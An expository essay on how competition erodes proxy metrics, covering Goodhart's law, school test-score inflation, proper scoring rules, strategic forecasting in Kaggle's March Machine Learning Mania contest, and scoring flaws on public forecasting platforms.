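# How competition erodes a proxy metric over time

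## How competition can separate a score from what it measures

A proxy metric is a score that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use test marks as a stand-in for learning, and AI developers use benchmark results as a stand-in for usefulness. Such scores are hard to do without, but they tend to become less reliable once people or machines compete on them, because a competitor can often raise the score without improving what it stands for. This can happen quickly, though some scores stay reliable for years.

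The *target* is what the organiser of a contest, test or training run wants. The *proxy* is the measurable score the organiser uses instead. A *round* is one cycle in which the competing agents, human or machine, see their scores and can change what they do. *Adaptation* is any change in their behaviour because of how the score works.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, high-poverty urban school district in the United States that tested its pupils every spring and published each school's results. The target was learning in mathematics, the proxy was the score on a commercial multiple-choice test, and a round was a school year. The adaptation was teaching to that particular test. After 1986 the district switched to another commercial test. It reported scores as grade equivalents, on which 3.7 is the national median for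 a third-grader in spring. The median school scored 4.25 in the old test's last year, 3.7 in the new test's first year, and 4.3 by 1990. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of third-grade classrooms. The median school scored 3.83, about four academic months below its 1986 result.

Children may try less hard on a test that does not count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test a few weeks after the official one. The results agreed to within one academic month, so motivation explains little of the gap unless practice offset a lack of effort.

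The general pattern has a name, Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later supplied the wording that most people know, in which a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. (Strathern's "target" is whatever people aim at, which in the vocabulary above is the proxy.)

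Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that this one phrase covers:

- **Regressional.** Anyone who selects on an imperfect score also selects for the error in it, so top scorers are usually less good than they look.
- **Extremal.** Very high scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the link between score and target. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk, as *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* points out.
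- **Causal.** Somebody raises the score by a route that bypasses the target, or acts on a correlation that runs the other way, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- **Adversarial.** Other agents, with aims of their own, exploit the organiser's reliance on the score. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the energy company Enron, which legally moved electricity prices in its own favour by timing maintenance around a known pricing system.

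Teaching to the test counts as adversarial because the teachers are responding to an incentive that the district created. Competition makes such responses likely. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues more generally that in any competitive social system, the competitors will aim at the proxy. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that selection on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that makes the proxy worse, but that the resulting failure is often only partial.

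### What selection does on its own

The regressional effect requires no adaptation, so it gives a baseline for everything else. Suppose each agent has a true quality, the target, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). The score is that quality plus independent noise drawn from the same distribution. The organiser picks the agent with the highest score.

| Number of agents | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected target | Expected target of the truly best agent |
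|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages about 1.54. The score here has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages about 2.2. The winner's expected quality is half its score, because quality and noise have the same distribution and so contribute equally, on average, to any given total. More generally, when the two are normal and independent, quality's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. If the variance of quality were three times that of noise, quality would make up three-quarters of the winner's score on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula that includes this rule as a special case.

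The winner's score overstates the winner's quality by 1.1 in a field of ten and by 2.3 in a field of a thousand, even though nobody in this example has cheated or changed what they do. The winner's true quality also doubles, so the organiser has no reason to regret the larger field.

The score becomes less informative near the top. Its correlation with the target is 0.71 across all agents, but about 0.38 within the top tenth of scorers and about 0.30 within the top hundredth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal noise this correlation eventually goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because the target keeps rising as the correlation falls.

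The effect of selecting for high scores depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. Normally distributed errors are rarely huge, but heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow a power law, are huge often enough that the very highest scores belong mostly to agents with an enormous error in their favour. In one heavy-tailed case, where the target has an upper limit, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that stricter selection first raises the expected target and then sharply lowers it, back to what a random choice would give. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two more general results for errors that are independent of the target. If the errors are light-tailed and the target has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the expected target without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and extremes of the target are much rarer than extremes of the error,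 the expected target returns to its average without selection.

The gains from selection can therefore disappear. If the noise is independent of the target, the winner is still on average at least as good as an agent picked at random, because a higher target never lowers an agent's chance of a high score. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the error depends on the target, with the largest errors where the target is poorest. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of this kind in which selection drives the target to its minimum.

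Adaptation can create that tie, because effort spent on the score may come out of the effort spent on the target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small model of this. The target is the sum of two qualities, x and y, but the proxy counts only x. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither quality can fall below zero. Suppose an agent starts with x = 2 and y = 2, a total of 4. The agent has spare resources and can raise x to 4 without lowering y, which brings the total to 6. After that, raising x further means lowering y, and the total falls as the proxy keeps rising. The proxy reaches its maximum of about 4.25 when y is zero, so the total is then about 4.25 too. For an agent who started with x = 3 and y = 3, maximizing the proxy would reduce the total from 6 to about 4.25.

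### Three forms of decay

*Inflation* occurs when the score rises by more than the target does. To detect it, an observer needs a second measure of the same target, taken at the beginning and end of the period, that the competitors had no reason to prepare for. American education has such a measure in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that is harder to teach to. RAND's *The Use and Misuse of Test Scores in Reform Debate* reports that scores in many state and local testing programmes rose much more than NAEP scores did.

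A score can inflate and still rank agents correctly. If coaching had added six months to every school's result, the order of the schools would have stayed the same. *Loss of discrimination* is a separate problem, in which the score no longer distinguishes better agents from worse ones. An observer can detect it by comparing the score with a trusted measure for many individual agents over several rounds and checking whether the correlation falls. Each comparison has to cover the same part of the field, because the correlation among leaders is low even when nobody adapts. In the school district, inflation was uneven enough that anyone choosing a school by its published score would have badly misjudged some of them. Five of 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on the old test than on the new one, and one of those five scored more than three years lower, while another five schools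 did slightly better on the old test.

*Reversal*, in which the score keeps rising while the target falls, takes the most data to establish. It requires a series of trusted measurements, because comparing only two dates can miss a peak between them. The school figures suggest inflation without reversal. Results on the old test did fall from 4.25 to 3.83 while results on the new one climbed, but teachers had been preparing pupils for the old test in 1986, so the fall may only reflect the loss of that earlier inflation. A fairer comparison uses two results for which the schools had not prepared. The new test gave 3.7 in its first year, and the old test gave 3.7 in 1990, after Koretz and colleagues converted the result to norms of about the same date as the new test's. The tests differ, so the match is rough, but it suggests that learning stood still while the official score rose by six months.

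A rising score may also reflect real improvement. Competition gives people a reason to work harder and to copy what succeeds, and supporters of test-based accountability expected it to produce real gains in achievement. They also defended teaching to the test, as long as teachers focus on the broad skills the test samples rather than its particular questions. On that view, much of what looks like adaptation to the test is ordinary teaching. Neth accepts that optimising a proxy can improve matters in the short run, and that people often have no workable alternative.

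The evidence for inflation also has critics. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the case relies heavily on the 1991 study, whose district and tests are unidentified. Koretz conceded to Tes, an education magazine, that there are relatively few American studies, but insisted that they are very consistent. Even in the 1991 study, the district's mathematics gains did not hold up on a different test, while the reading results were less clear. The median school's reading score hardly recovered after the change of test, and by 1990 there was next to no gap between the old test and the new one. Coaching can also hardly explain some gains elsewhere. Between 1973 and 1986, according to RAND, the gap in mathematics between black and white 17-year-olds narrowed by 28 percent on the NAEP itself. This shows that a rise in scores can hold up on a test that is hard to teach to, though not that competition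 caused the improvement.

### Counting time

The mathematics above concerns where a score ends up, not how fast it gets there. Neth states explicitly that nothing follows about the rate without further assumptions about the path the competitors take. The rate therefore has to be observed, and observers have measured time in several different ways.

A school district adapts in yearly rounds, and most of the recovery on the new mathematics test came in a single round, between its first and second years. In a data science competition, the natural unit is the submission, and one team may make dozens. Public AI benchmarks have no fixed rounds, so adaptation to them is usually measured by calendar month. Developers who train a language model against a reward model, a second model that scores its outputs, can instead measure how far training has moved the first model from its starting point, usually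 with the KL divergence. If P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to an output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, the divergence is the sum over all outputs of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the probabilities have not changed and grows as the trained model favours outputs that the original would rarely have produced.

These units have no fixed conversion, so speeds are directly comparable only between cases that use the same unit. Four rounds took the school district four years, but would take a team with one submission a day less than a week. A score that has lasted a decade may be robust, or its competitors may have had few chances to learn from it.

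### Scoring rules that reward honesty

In forecasting, the organiser can remove one motive for adapting to the score by choosing the right formula. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could be tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that was meant not to distort them.

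Statisticians now call such a formula a *proper scoring rule*. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the two best-known examples, both written as penalties, so lower is better. Let p be the reported probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

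- **Brier score:** (p − y)²
- **Logarithmic score:** −log p if the event happens, and −log(1 − p) if it does not

(Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1.)

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the squared term, which is smallest, at zero, when p = q. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

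A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 90% and 0.30 from reporting certainty. A formula that looks just as reasonable can fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from the honest report and 0.30 from claiming certainty, and would learn to exaggerate. Scoring forecasts as right or wrong is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. The score depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

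The two strictly proper rules differ most in how they treat overconfidence. The Brier penalty has a maximum, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite when a forecaster assigns zero probability to something that then happens. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice can affect the standings because two proper rules may rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how many questions they answer.

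The guarantee that honesty is the best strategy under a proper scoring rule also holds only for forecasters who want the best expected score. A prize for finishing ahead of other people gives forecasters a different aim, so the algebra above no longer applies.

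## An annual basketball forecasting contest, 2014 to 2026

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-prediction competitions, has offered prizes of this kind since 2014 in its March Machine Learning Mania contest. Entrants forecast the games of the American college basketball championship, a knockout tournament held each spring. The target is accurate probabilities, and the proxy is a contestant's place in the final ranking. A round lasts a year because entrants must submit before the tournament starts and can't make changes until the next one.

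The contest comes close to isolating the effect of the prize. In almost every year the organisers have used a proper scoring rule, and entrants cannot look up the answers because nobody has played the games yet. *Introduction to the NCAA men's basketball prediction methods issue* (Glickman and Sonas, 2015) points out that this removed the usual worry about leaked answers. If entrants drift away from honest forecasts, the reward for rank is the likely cause.

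### The first contest and how much of it was luck

Kaggle asked contestants to estimate the probability that one team would beat the other in each of the 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams. It scored their predictions for the 63 games of the main tournament by average log loss, where lower is better. A contestant who answered 50% to everything would score 0.693. Each contestant could submit two sets of predictions, and only the better one counted. First place paid $15,000.

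Lopez and Matthews (2014), in *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success*, describe how they won it. They fitted one statistical model to Las Vegas point spreads, which are the betting market's forecasts of the winning margin, and another to ratings of how efficiently each team scores and defends. The winning entry gave the spreads a quarter of the weight and the ratings three-quarters. Their other entry reversed the weights. The two scored 0.530 and 0.541, good enough for first and fourth place in a field of 433 entries from 248 contestants. (Glickman and Sonas, who helped to run the contest, count 428 entries from 243.)

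The winners, Lopez and Matthews, then estimated how lucky they had been. They took all 433 entries, assumed that one of their own two contained the true odds for every game, and simulated the tournament 10,000 times. That entry came first in 12% of the simulations and reached the top ten in 44%, with a median finish of 14th. When they assumed their other entry was the correct one, it came first in 16% and reached the top ten in 49%. An entry picked at random would win about 0.2% of the time, so a contestant who knew the true odds would be at least fifty times as likely to win but would still usually lose. When Lopez and Matthews instead took the median forecast of the actual top ten as the truth, each of their entries won only about 2% of the time.

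The ranking did measure some skill. According to Glickman and Sonas, eight contestants called at least 46 of the 63 games correctly, whereas none of more than 60 published expert ratings did. That comparison slightly favors the contest because it selects the best eight of 243 after the event. But a single year's ranking cannot reliably distinguish the best contestant from dozens of good ones, even when everybody is honest. For example, Pleuss and Turner (2026) report in *Model Deep Dive* that they finished second of 707 in 2021 and 430th of 930 in 2022, after only minor changes to their model.

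### What one bet is worth

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use a single event to show how a prize for ranking first can reward a dishonest forecast. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance, and a rival believes 90% and says so. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance by their own estimate. Reporting 95% instead raises their chance of winning to 80%, because they now win if the event happens, but it also raises their expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.18.

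With 63 games, each forecast has a smaller effect, but some gambling is still worthwhile. Suppose a contestant believes a game is a toss-up but enters 100% for one side. A 50% forecast would have given a log loss of 0.693 whoever won. If the chosen side wins, the log loss is zero, and the average over 63 games improves by 0.693/63, or 0.011. If it loses, the log loss is infinite and the entry can no longer win. Entering 99.9% avoids an infinite loss, but a wrong answer still worsens the average by about 0.099.

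*Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit* (Arfa and Femiano, 2015) reports a winning score of 0.439 and a median of 0.489 among 341 contestants in the 2015 contest. Arfa and Femiano's entry came 79th with 0.480. One successful bet, which improves a score by 0.011, would have covered more than a fifth of the gap between the median and winning scores. Five would have taken a median entry to 0.434, ahead of the winner. The chance of calling five toss-ups correctly is 1 in 32, so if a hundred contestants with median forecasts had each tried it, choosing sides at random, about three would have beaten the winning score.

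Arfa and Femiano advised contestants who wanted to stand out from the field to gamble more by adjusting their forecasts for a few games by hand. They wrote that most of the top teams, and most of the bottom ones, had done this. This was their impression as participants rather than a count, but it fits the arithmetic, which implies that gamblers will tend to finish near the top or bottom of the table. If they were right, manual adjustment was common by the second round.

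A contestant with two entries could remove the risk by submitting the same forecasts twice, except that one entry makes team A certain to win a toss-up in the first round and the other makes team B certain. One entry must gain 0.011. The other is ruined, but only the better entry counts. This is pure inflation, because the score improves by a known amount and the contestant has learned nothing about basketball. If every contestant did it, all their scores would improve equally and the order would stay the same. The trick works best on an even game, because a win by a 70% favourite would gain only about 0.006. It also covers only one game, since two games have four possible combinations of results and two entries can cover only two.

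### Forecasting the other forecasters

By 2016 the contest paid the top five, from $10,000 for first place to $1,000 for fifth, and contestants often discussed whether to gamble. That March, adamwlev's *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition* tested the question by simulating 700 tournaments of 63 games. The 900 simulated contestants all knew the true odds, but each added a different amount of random noise to them, from none to a great deal. Those who added the least noise had the best average position, as expected under a proper scoring rule, but the 88 most accurate contestants never won any money. Their entries were nearly identical, so in each tournament some of the hundreds of noisier entries happened to fit the results better than all of them.

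Exaggeration did not help in the same way. When the imaginary contestants instead pushed every forecast towards the favourite by different amounts, the one who did not push took about half of the first prizes. That contestant's honest entry was unusual in the field and could win whenever there were many upsets. Together, the two results suggest that a rank prize rewards being different from the field more than it rewards boldness. Real contestants do not know the true odds, so adamwlev repeated the test with 30 grades of accuracy. Among contestants of the same grade, adding noise still improved a contestant's chance of winning, while the results for exaggeration were mixed.

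If the reward depends on what others submit, a contestant can gain by forecasting their entries too. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, did so in 2017 and won. *wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post, reproduces long extracts from the interview he gave to Kaggle after winning. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what rivals were likely to submit. He could build the second because entries from earlier years were available, and he fitted it to those from 2015. He then simulated 10,000 tournaments, each with its own leaderboard of rival entries. He drew many pairs of possible entries from the forecasts that were plausible under his model of the games, and kept the pair that most often put him in the top five.

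Landgraf estimated that his model's average forecast, submitted unchanged, would have had a 15% chance of a top-five finish, and that the chosen pair of entries had a 25% chance. Some of that gain may come from having two entries instead of one. Both estimates depend on his model of the rivals, which predicted the fifth-place score well for 2017 but underestimated the number of good entries. Even so, most of the 25% came from ordinary forecasting skill. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports more than 440 other competitors, so a contestant picked at random would have had about a 1% chance.

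Battelle, Landgraf's employer, also reported on his plans for 2018, when the prize money rose to $50,000 and Kaggle paid only the top three. Landgraf entered again with a colleague, hoping to improve the optimisation, and put his chance of a top-three finish at about 4%. Cutting the paid places from five to three would by itself lower the figure from the earlier 25%, so the fall does not necessarily mean that rivals had caught up with his method.

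### From log loss to the Brier score

Kaggle switched the contest's scoring rule from log loss to the Brier score in 2023, according to Pleuss and Turner. *The Competition*, a classroom exercise built around the 2023 contest, also describes the Brier score as the rule. Neither source gives Kaggle's reason, but a plausible one is that the Brier score limits how much a single overconfident forecast can hurt an entrant's score. The 2023 contest also covered the women's tournament, which doubled the number of games that counted.

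The change made gambling safer. The figures below show how entering 100% instead of 50% on a toss-up changes the average score. A negative figure is an improvement.

| Result of the bet | Log loss, 63 games | Brier, 63 games | Brier, 126 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| Wrong | Unlimited penalty | +0.012 | +0.006 |

The gain looks much smaller under Brier, but the gaps between contestants are smaller too. For forecasts near 50%, a given difference in probability changes log loss about twice as much as the Brier penalty. A Brier gain of 0.004 is therefore worth about 0.008 of log loss, so over 63 games a correct bet lost only about a quarter of its value. A wrong bet, which had been ruinous under log loss, lost three times the possible gain under Brier.

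*The Competition* shows students how to place such bets and warns them to be careful. One example gives South Florida's women a 100% chance of beating Marquette, and another gives Kansas a 100% chance of winning every game it might play in the men's tournament. A team that loses is eliminated, so the Kansas bet can fail only once. That defeat would add at most 1/126, or about 0.008, to the average Brier score, but under log loss it would have made the entry's score infinite.

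None of this helps a contestant who wants the best expected score. In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, LaRock (2026) describes being tempted to lower a favourite's 93% because upsets happen, then working out that any such adjustment makes the Brier score worse on average. That is true if the model's 93% is correct, but lowering the number helps if the model is overconfident. Pleuss and Turner found that, on past tournaments, moving their forecasts either towards or away from 50% worsened the score. LaRock left the model's forecasts alone and finished 21st of 3,485 in 2026. Both findings are consistent with adamwlev's simulation, in which honest entries had the best average position but won no money.

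The entry rule has also changed. According to *Kaggle Competition* (2026), a guide for students at Carnegie Mellon University, contestants in 2026 could upload five files a day but had to choose one to count. They can therefore no longer gamble by using two entries to back both sides of a game.

In 2024 Kaggle replaced probabilities with brackets, each naming a winner for every game. Contestants submitted between 1 and 100,000 brackets and received one score for the whole set. CLIST, a website that tracks programming contests, labels that year's scoring a "custom metric". A contestant could still express a 70% chance by having a team win in 70% of the brackets, but the scores are on a different scale from other years'. Kaggle went back to probabilities in 2025, and krishnaura45 (2025) reported in *bracket brain* a finish of 53rd out of 1,727 that year.

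| Year | Field | Scoring | A published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 248 contestants | Log loss | 1st: 0.530 (Lopez and Matthews) |
| 2015 | 341 contestants | Log loss | 1st: 0.439 (Arfa and Femiano) |
| 2021 | 707 | Log loss | 2nd: 0.556 (Pleuss and Turner) |
| 2022 | 930 | Log loss | 430th: 0.653 (Pleuss and Turner) |
| 2023 | 1,033 | Brier | 737th: 0.222 (Pleuss and Turner) |
| 2024 | 821 | Custom | 26th: 0.058 (Pleuss and Turner) |
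| 2025 | 1,727 | Brier | 53rd: 0.109 (krishnaura45) |
| 2026 | 3,485 | Brier | 21st: 0.120 (LaRock) |

These scores cannot show whether forecasts have improved or worsened, because each year's games are different. In 2022, a year of many upsets, Pleuss and Turner placed near the middle of the field with 0.653, not far from the 0.693 a contestant would get by answering 50% every time. To detect a trend, an observer would have to compare each year's entries with a fixed reference, such as bookmakers' odds for the same games.

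The field roughly doubled in 2025 and again in 2026. Ready-made code has made it easier to enter. Kim, who published a forecasting notebook for the 2026 contest, notes that other contestants had explicitly offered their own as starting points, and LaRock mentions a starter notebook from Kaggle itself that used Google's Gemini models. *The Competition* likewise gave students published team ratings and the code to turn them into an entry. Contestants share code freely, but these examples don't show that many of them copied past winners. Copying would matter for the prize, since adamwlev's accurate contestants lost to the noisy ones when the field was full of similar forecasts.

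### What the theory predicts

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same incentive more generally. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses two forecasters who report on one event and who each care about both a payment based on a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Witkowski and colleagues summarise the result as showing that forecasters who care about their relative rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

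*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) works out a simple case in which one forecaster knows the odds and the other knows nothing. Suppose the event has a 90% favourite. If both are honest, they report 90% and 50%, and the ignorant forecaster wins only when the favourite loses, 10% of the time. The ignorant forecaster can do better by picking a side at random and reporting it as certain. The informed forecaster's best response is to report certainty for the favourite. Half the time the two reports agree and the forecasters draw lots for the prize. Otherwise, the ignorant forecaster wins if the favourite loses. The ignorant forecaster's chance of winning is therefore 25% plus 5%, or 30%, three times what it was under honest reporting.

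Monroe and colleagues prove that, in at least one case, the best forecaster gains by being too cautious, even in the long run. Many people had expected this problem to fade as the number of events grew. The paper quotes the mathematician David Aldous, who wrote that "in the long run it is best to be honest".

Suppose a contest has 32 events, each with a 90% favourite. One forecaster knows which side is the favourite in each event, and all the rivals know nothing and report 50%. The informed forecaster gives each favourite probability r, and a share s of the favourites lose. The forecaster's average Brier penalty is (1 − s)(1 − r)² + sr², and the rivals' is 0.25, so the forecaster wins whenever s is below (1.5 − r)/2. Honestly reporting 90% wins if fewer than 30% of the favourites lose. Reporting 70% wins if fewer than 40% lose, which covers every case where the honest report wins and some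 others. Monroe and colleagues call this hedging. A basketball team does something similar when it slows play to protect a late lead, giving up chances to score.

Their theorem applies to the Brier score, not log loss. It holds for any number of events, even if rivals are only approximately honest. The forecasts it predicts are far from the truth, but they give the forecaster only a tiny advantage, because an honest forecaster would already win almost every contest. With 32 events, the honest forecaster would lose about 1 contest in 1,200, and the hedger about 1 in 180,000. Both rates would be lower with more events.

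Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which rank prizes do little harm. They consider two forecasters who are unsure of each other's reports and of the results, and who each think they have between about a 20% and 80% chance of winning. In that range, the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score. Trying to win is then nearly the same as trying to get the best expected score, so forecasters report something close to their true beliefs. The largest possible departure from honesty shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of events, so sixteen times as many events would halve it. But over many events even a small difference in skill decides the contest, so the weaker forecaster has no real chance of winning and the conditions no longer hold.

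March Machine Learning Mania fits neither case well. No contestant is far ahead, since even one who knew the true odds would win only about one year in eight, and each faces hundreds of rivals instead of one. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that even good forecasters will exaggerate in such a field, because each has to beat the best score among all the others, which is usually much better than an honest forecaster can expect to get. They cite Landgraf's win as behaviour that fits this conjecture.

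A contest that fails to elicit honest probabilities can still identify the best forecaster, which may be all the organiser wants. Monroe and colleagues are more hopeful about this second goal. They conjecture that, with enough events, the best forecaster will still get the highest score with high probability, even when reports are far from honest. They add that this might not hold if forecasters spend time on strategy instead of improving their forecasts.

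Exaggerated forecasts can be useful when an organiser combines them. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of strategic forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts. The result comes from a model in which forecasters share some information and hold some privately. A likely explanation is that honest forecasters all rely on the shared information, so the average of their forecasts gives it too much weight, while strategic forecasters rely more on what only they know. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average and can take advantage of honest forecasts.

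### Drawing the winner by lottery

An organiser could restore honest forecasting by paying every forecaster according to their score. Few do, because a single large prize attracts more attention and costs less to administer. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and results fully determine who wins a single prize, no rule can make honesty strictly the best policy in every situation. They therefore choose the winner partly at random.

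Their basic method gives each forecaster a lottery ticket whose chance of winning depends on accuracy. Let n be the number of forecasters, and let Rᵢ be forecaster i's score on a scale from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier penalty. Forecaster i wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average score of the other forecasters).

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to one. Forecasters cannot affect each other's scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting what they believe. When there are several events, the organiser averages the probabilities over all of them.

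Under the highest-score rule, the forecaster who believed 80% could raise the chance of beating the one who believed 90% from 20% to 80% by reporting 95% instead of an honest 80%. In the lottery, the same exaggeration lowers that forecaster's chance of winning from 50.5% to 49.4%.

The method's drawback is that the prize often goes to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. More accurate forecasters always have a better chance of winning, but with n contestants nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. For the 248 contestants of 2014, that limit is 0.8%. Lopez and Matthews estimated that an entry with the true odds would have a 12% chance under the ordinary rule. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no method that makes honest forecasting the best strategy picks the better forecaster more often than theirs. Their method also requires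 a score with upper and lower limits. Log loss has no upper limit, so Kaggle could not have used the method with log loss, its scoring rule before 2023.

A variant of the lottery does better when there are many events. The organiser holds a separate draw for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. But 63 games are far too few for 248 contestants. Most would win no draws, and two or three wins would usually be enough for the prize. A contestant whose Brier penalty averaged 0.05 less than everyone else's would win the prize only about 1 time in 220.

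The variant also guarantees honest forecasts only if forecasters treat the events as unrelated, so that news about one would not change their view of another. Games in a knockout tournament are related. Arfa and Femiano observe that a low-ranked team that wins its first two games has shown it is better than people thought, so its chances in the next game should go up.

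## Forecasting platforms that revised their scoring rules

Organisers of long-running contests do not always replace a scoring rule when they learn it is faulty. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team with a large pool of volunteer forecasters, competed in yearly forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project noticed that the scoring rule was improper and told IARPA, but other participants voted to keep it.

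### A flaw that stayed in place

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a scoring flaw on Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the Good Judgment Project's commercial successor, and on CSET-Foretell, a similar site for questions about technology and security. Both used the Brier score, which is proper for a single forecast. But questions stayed open for months and forecasters could update daily, so the sites averaged each forecaster's daily penalties over the time the question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed early, and the average covered only the few days before the event.

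Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, the final penalty is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, those two weeks make up only 2/52 of the average, so the penalty is (2/52)p². The expected penalty is therefore

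0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest when p is about 74%. An honest report of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081, and the false report of 74% has one of 0.026.

Shorter windows make the problem worse. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance after that, the best report for the first day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but this appears to be a slip, since their own formula also gives 88%.) The fix is to weight every day by the question's planned length, so that two weeks of a one-year question count for 2/52 even if it closes early. Metaculus, another public forecasting site, already did this. It added an explanation to its help page because new users were so often surprised to earn less from questions that closed early.

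At least one forecaster on CSET-Foretell, a user in the site's top 1%, had noticed the opportunity. On a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years, the user commented that a yes would bring a lot of points, while a no would take years to resolve, by which time the user would probably no longer care. Sempere and Lawsen also point to a question on Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. In their view, the crowd's probability started too high. It then fell roughly as the faulty rule would reward. They doubt that forecasters did this deliberately. People who treat their scores as feedback can drift towards whatever scores well without working out why.

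The flaw may also have helped the project's winning method, which combined many people's forecasts and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, for example from 70% to 85%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the faulty rule sometimes rewards such a push even when the original number was right. In their example, an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's life and no chance after that. Reporting 75% instead of 60% lowers the expected penalty from 0.168 to 0.150. Under an ordinary Brier score, the same change would raise the penalty from 0.240 to 0.263.

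Made-up examples suggest that exploiting the rule might have been worth 10% to 20% of the score. Good Judgment's published figures put its best forecasters 35% to 72% ahead of every other research team, so the project would have won anyway. Both numbers are uncertain, because the first is extrapolated from those examples and the second is Good Judgment's own account. Together they suggest that scores were somewhat inflated but still distinguished stronger from weaker performance almost as well, at least between teams.

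Good Judgment replied to Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the problem since the IARPA tournaments, and that its "superforecasters" used a private platform with a proper scoring rule. But Good Judgment drew new superforecasters from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open, which still used the improper rule in 2021, about six years after the tournaments ended.

### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

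Forecasters can also improve their scores without misreporting anything, by choosing which questions to answer. On a site that ranks people by their average Brier score, someone who averages 0.16 does better to skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Even a perfect forecast of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21, which would worsen their average. The organiser therefore loses forecasts on the least certain questions.

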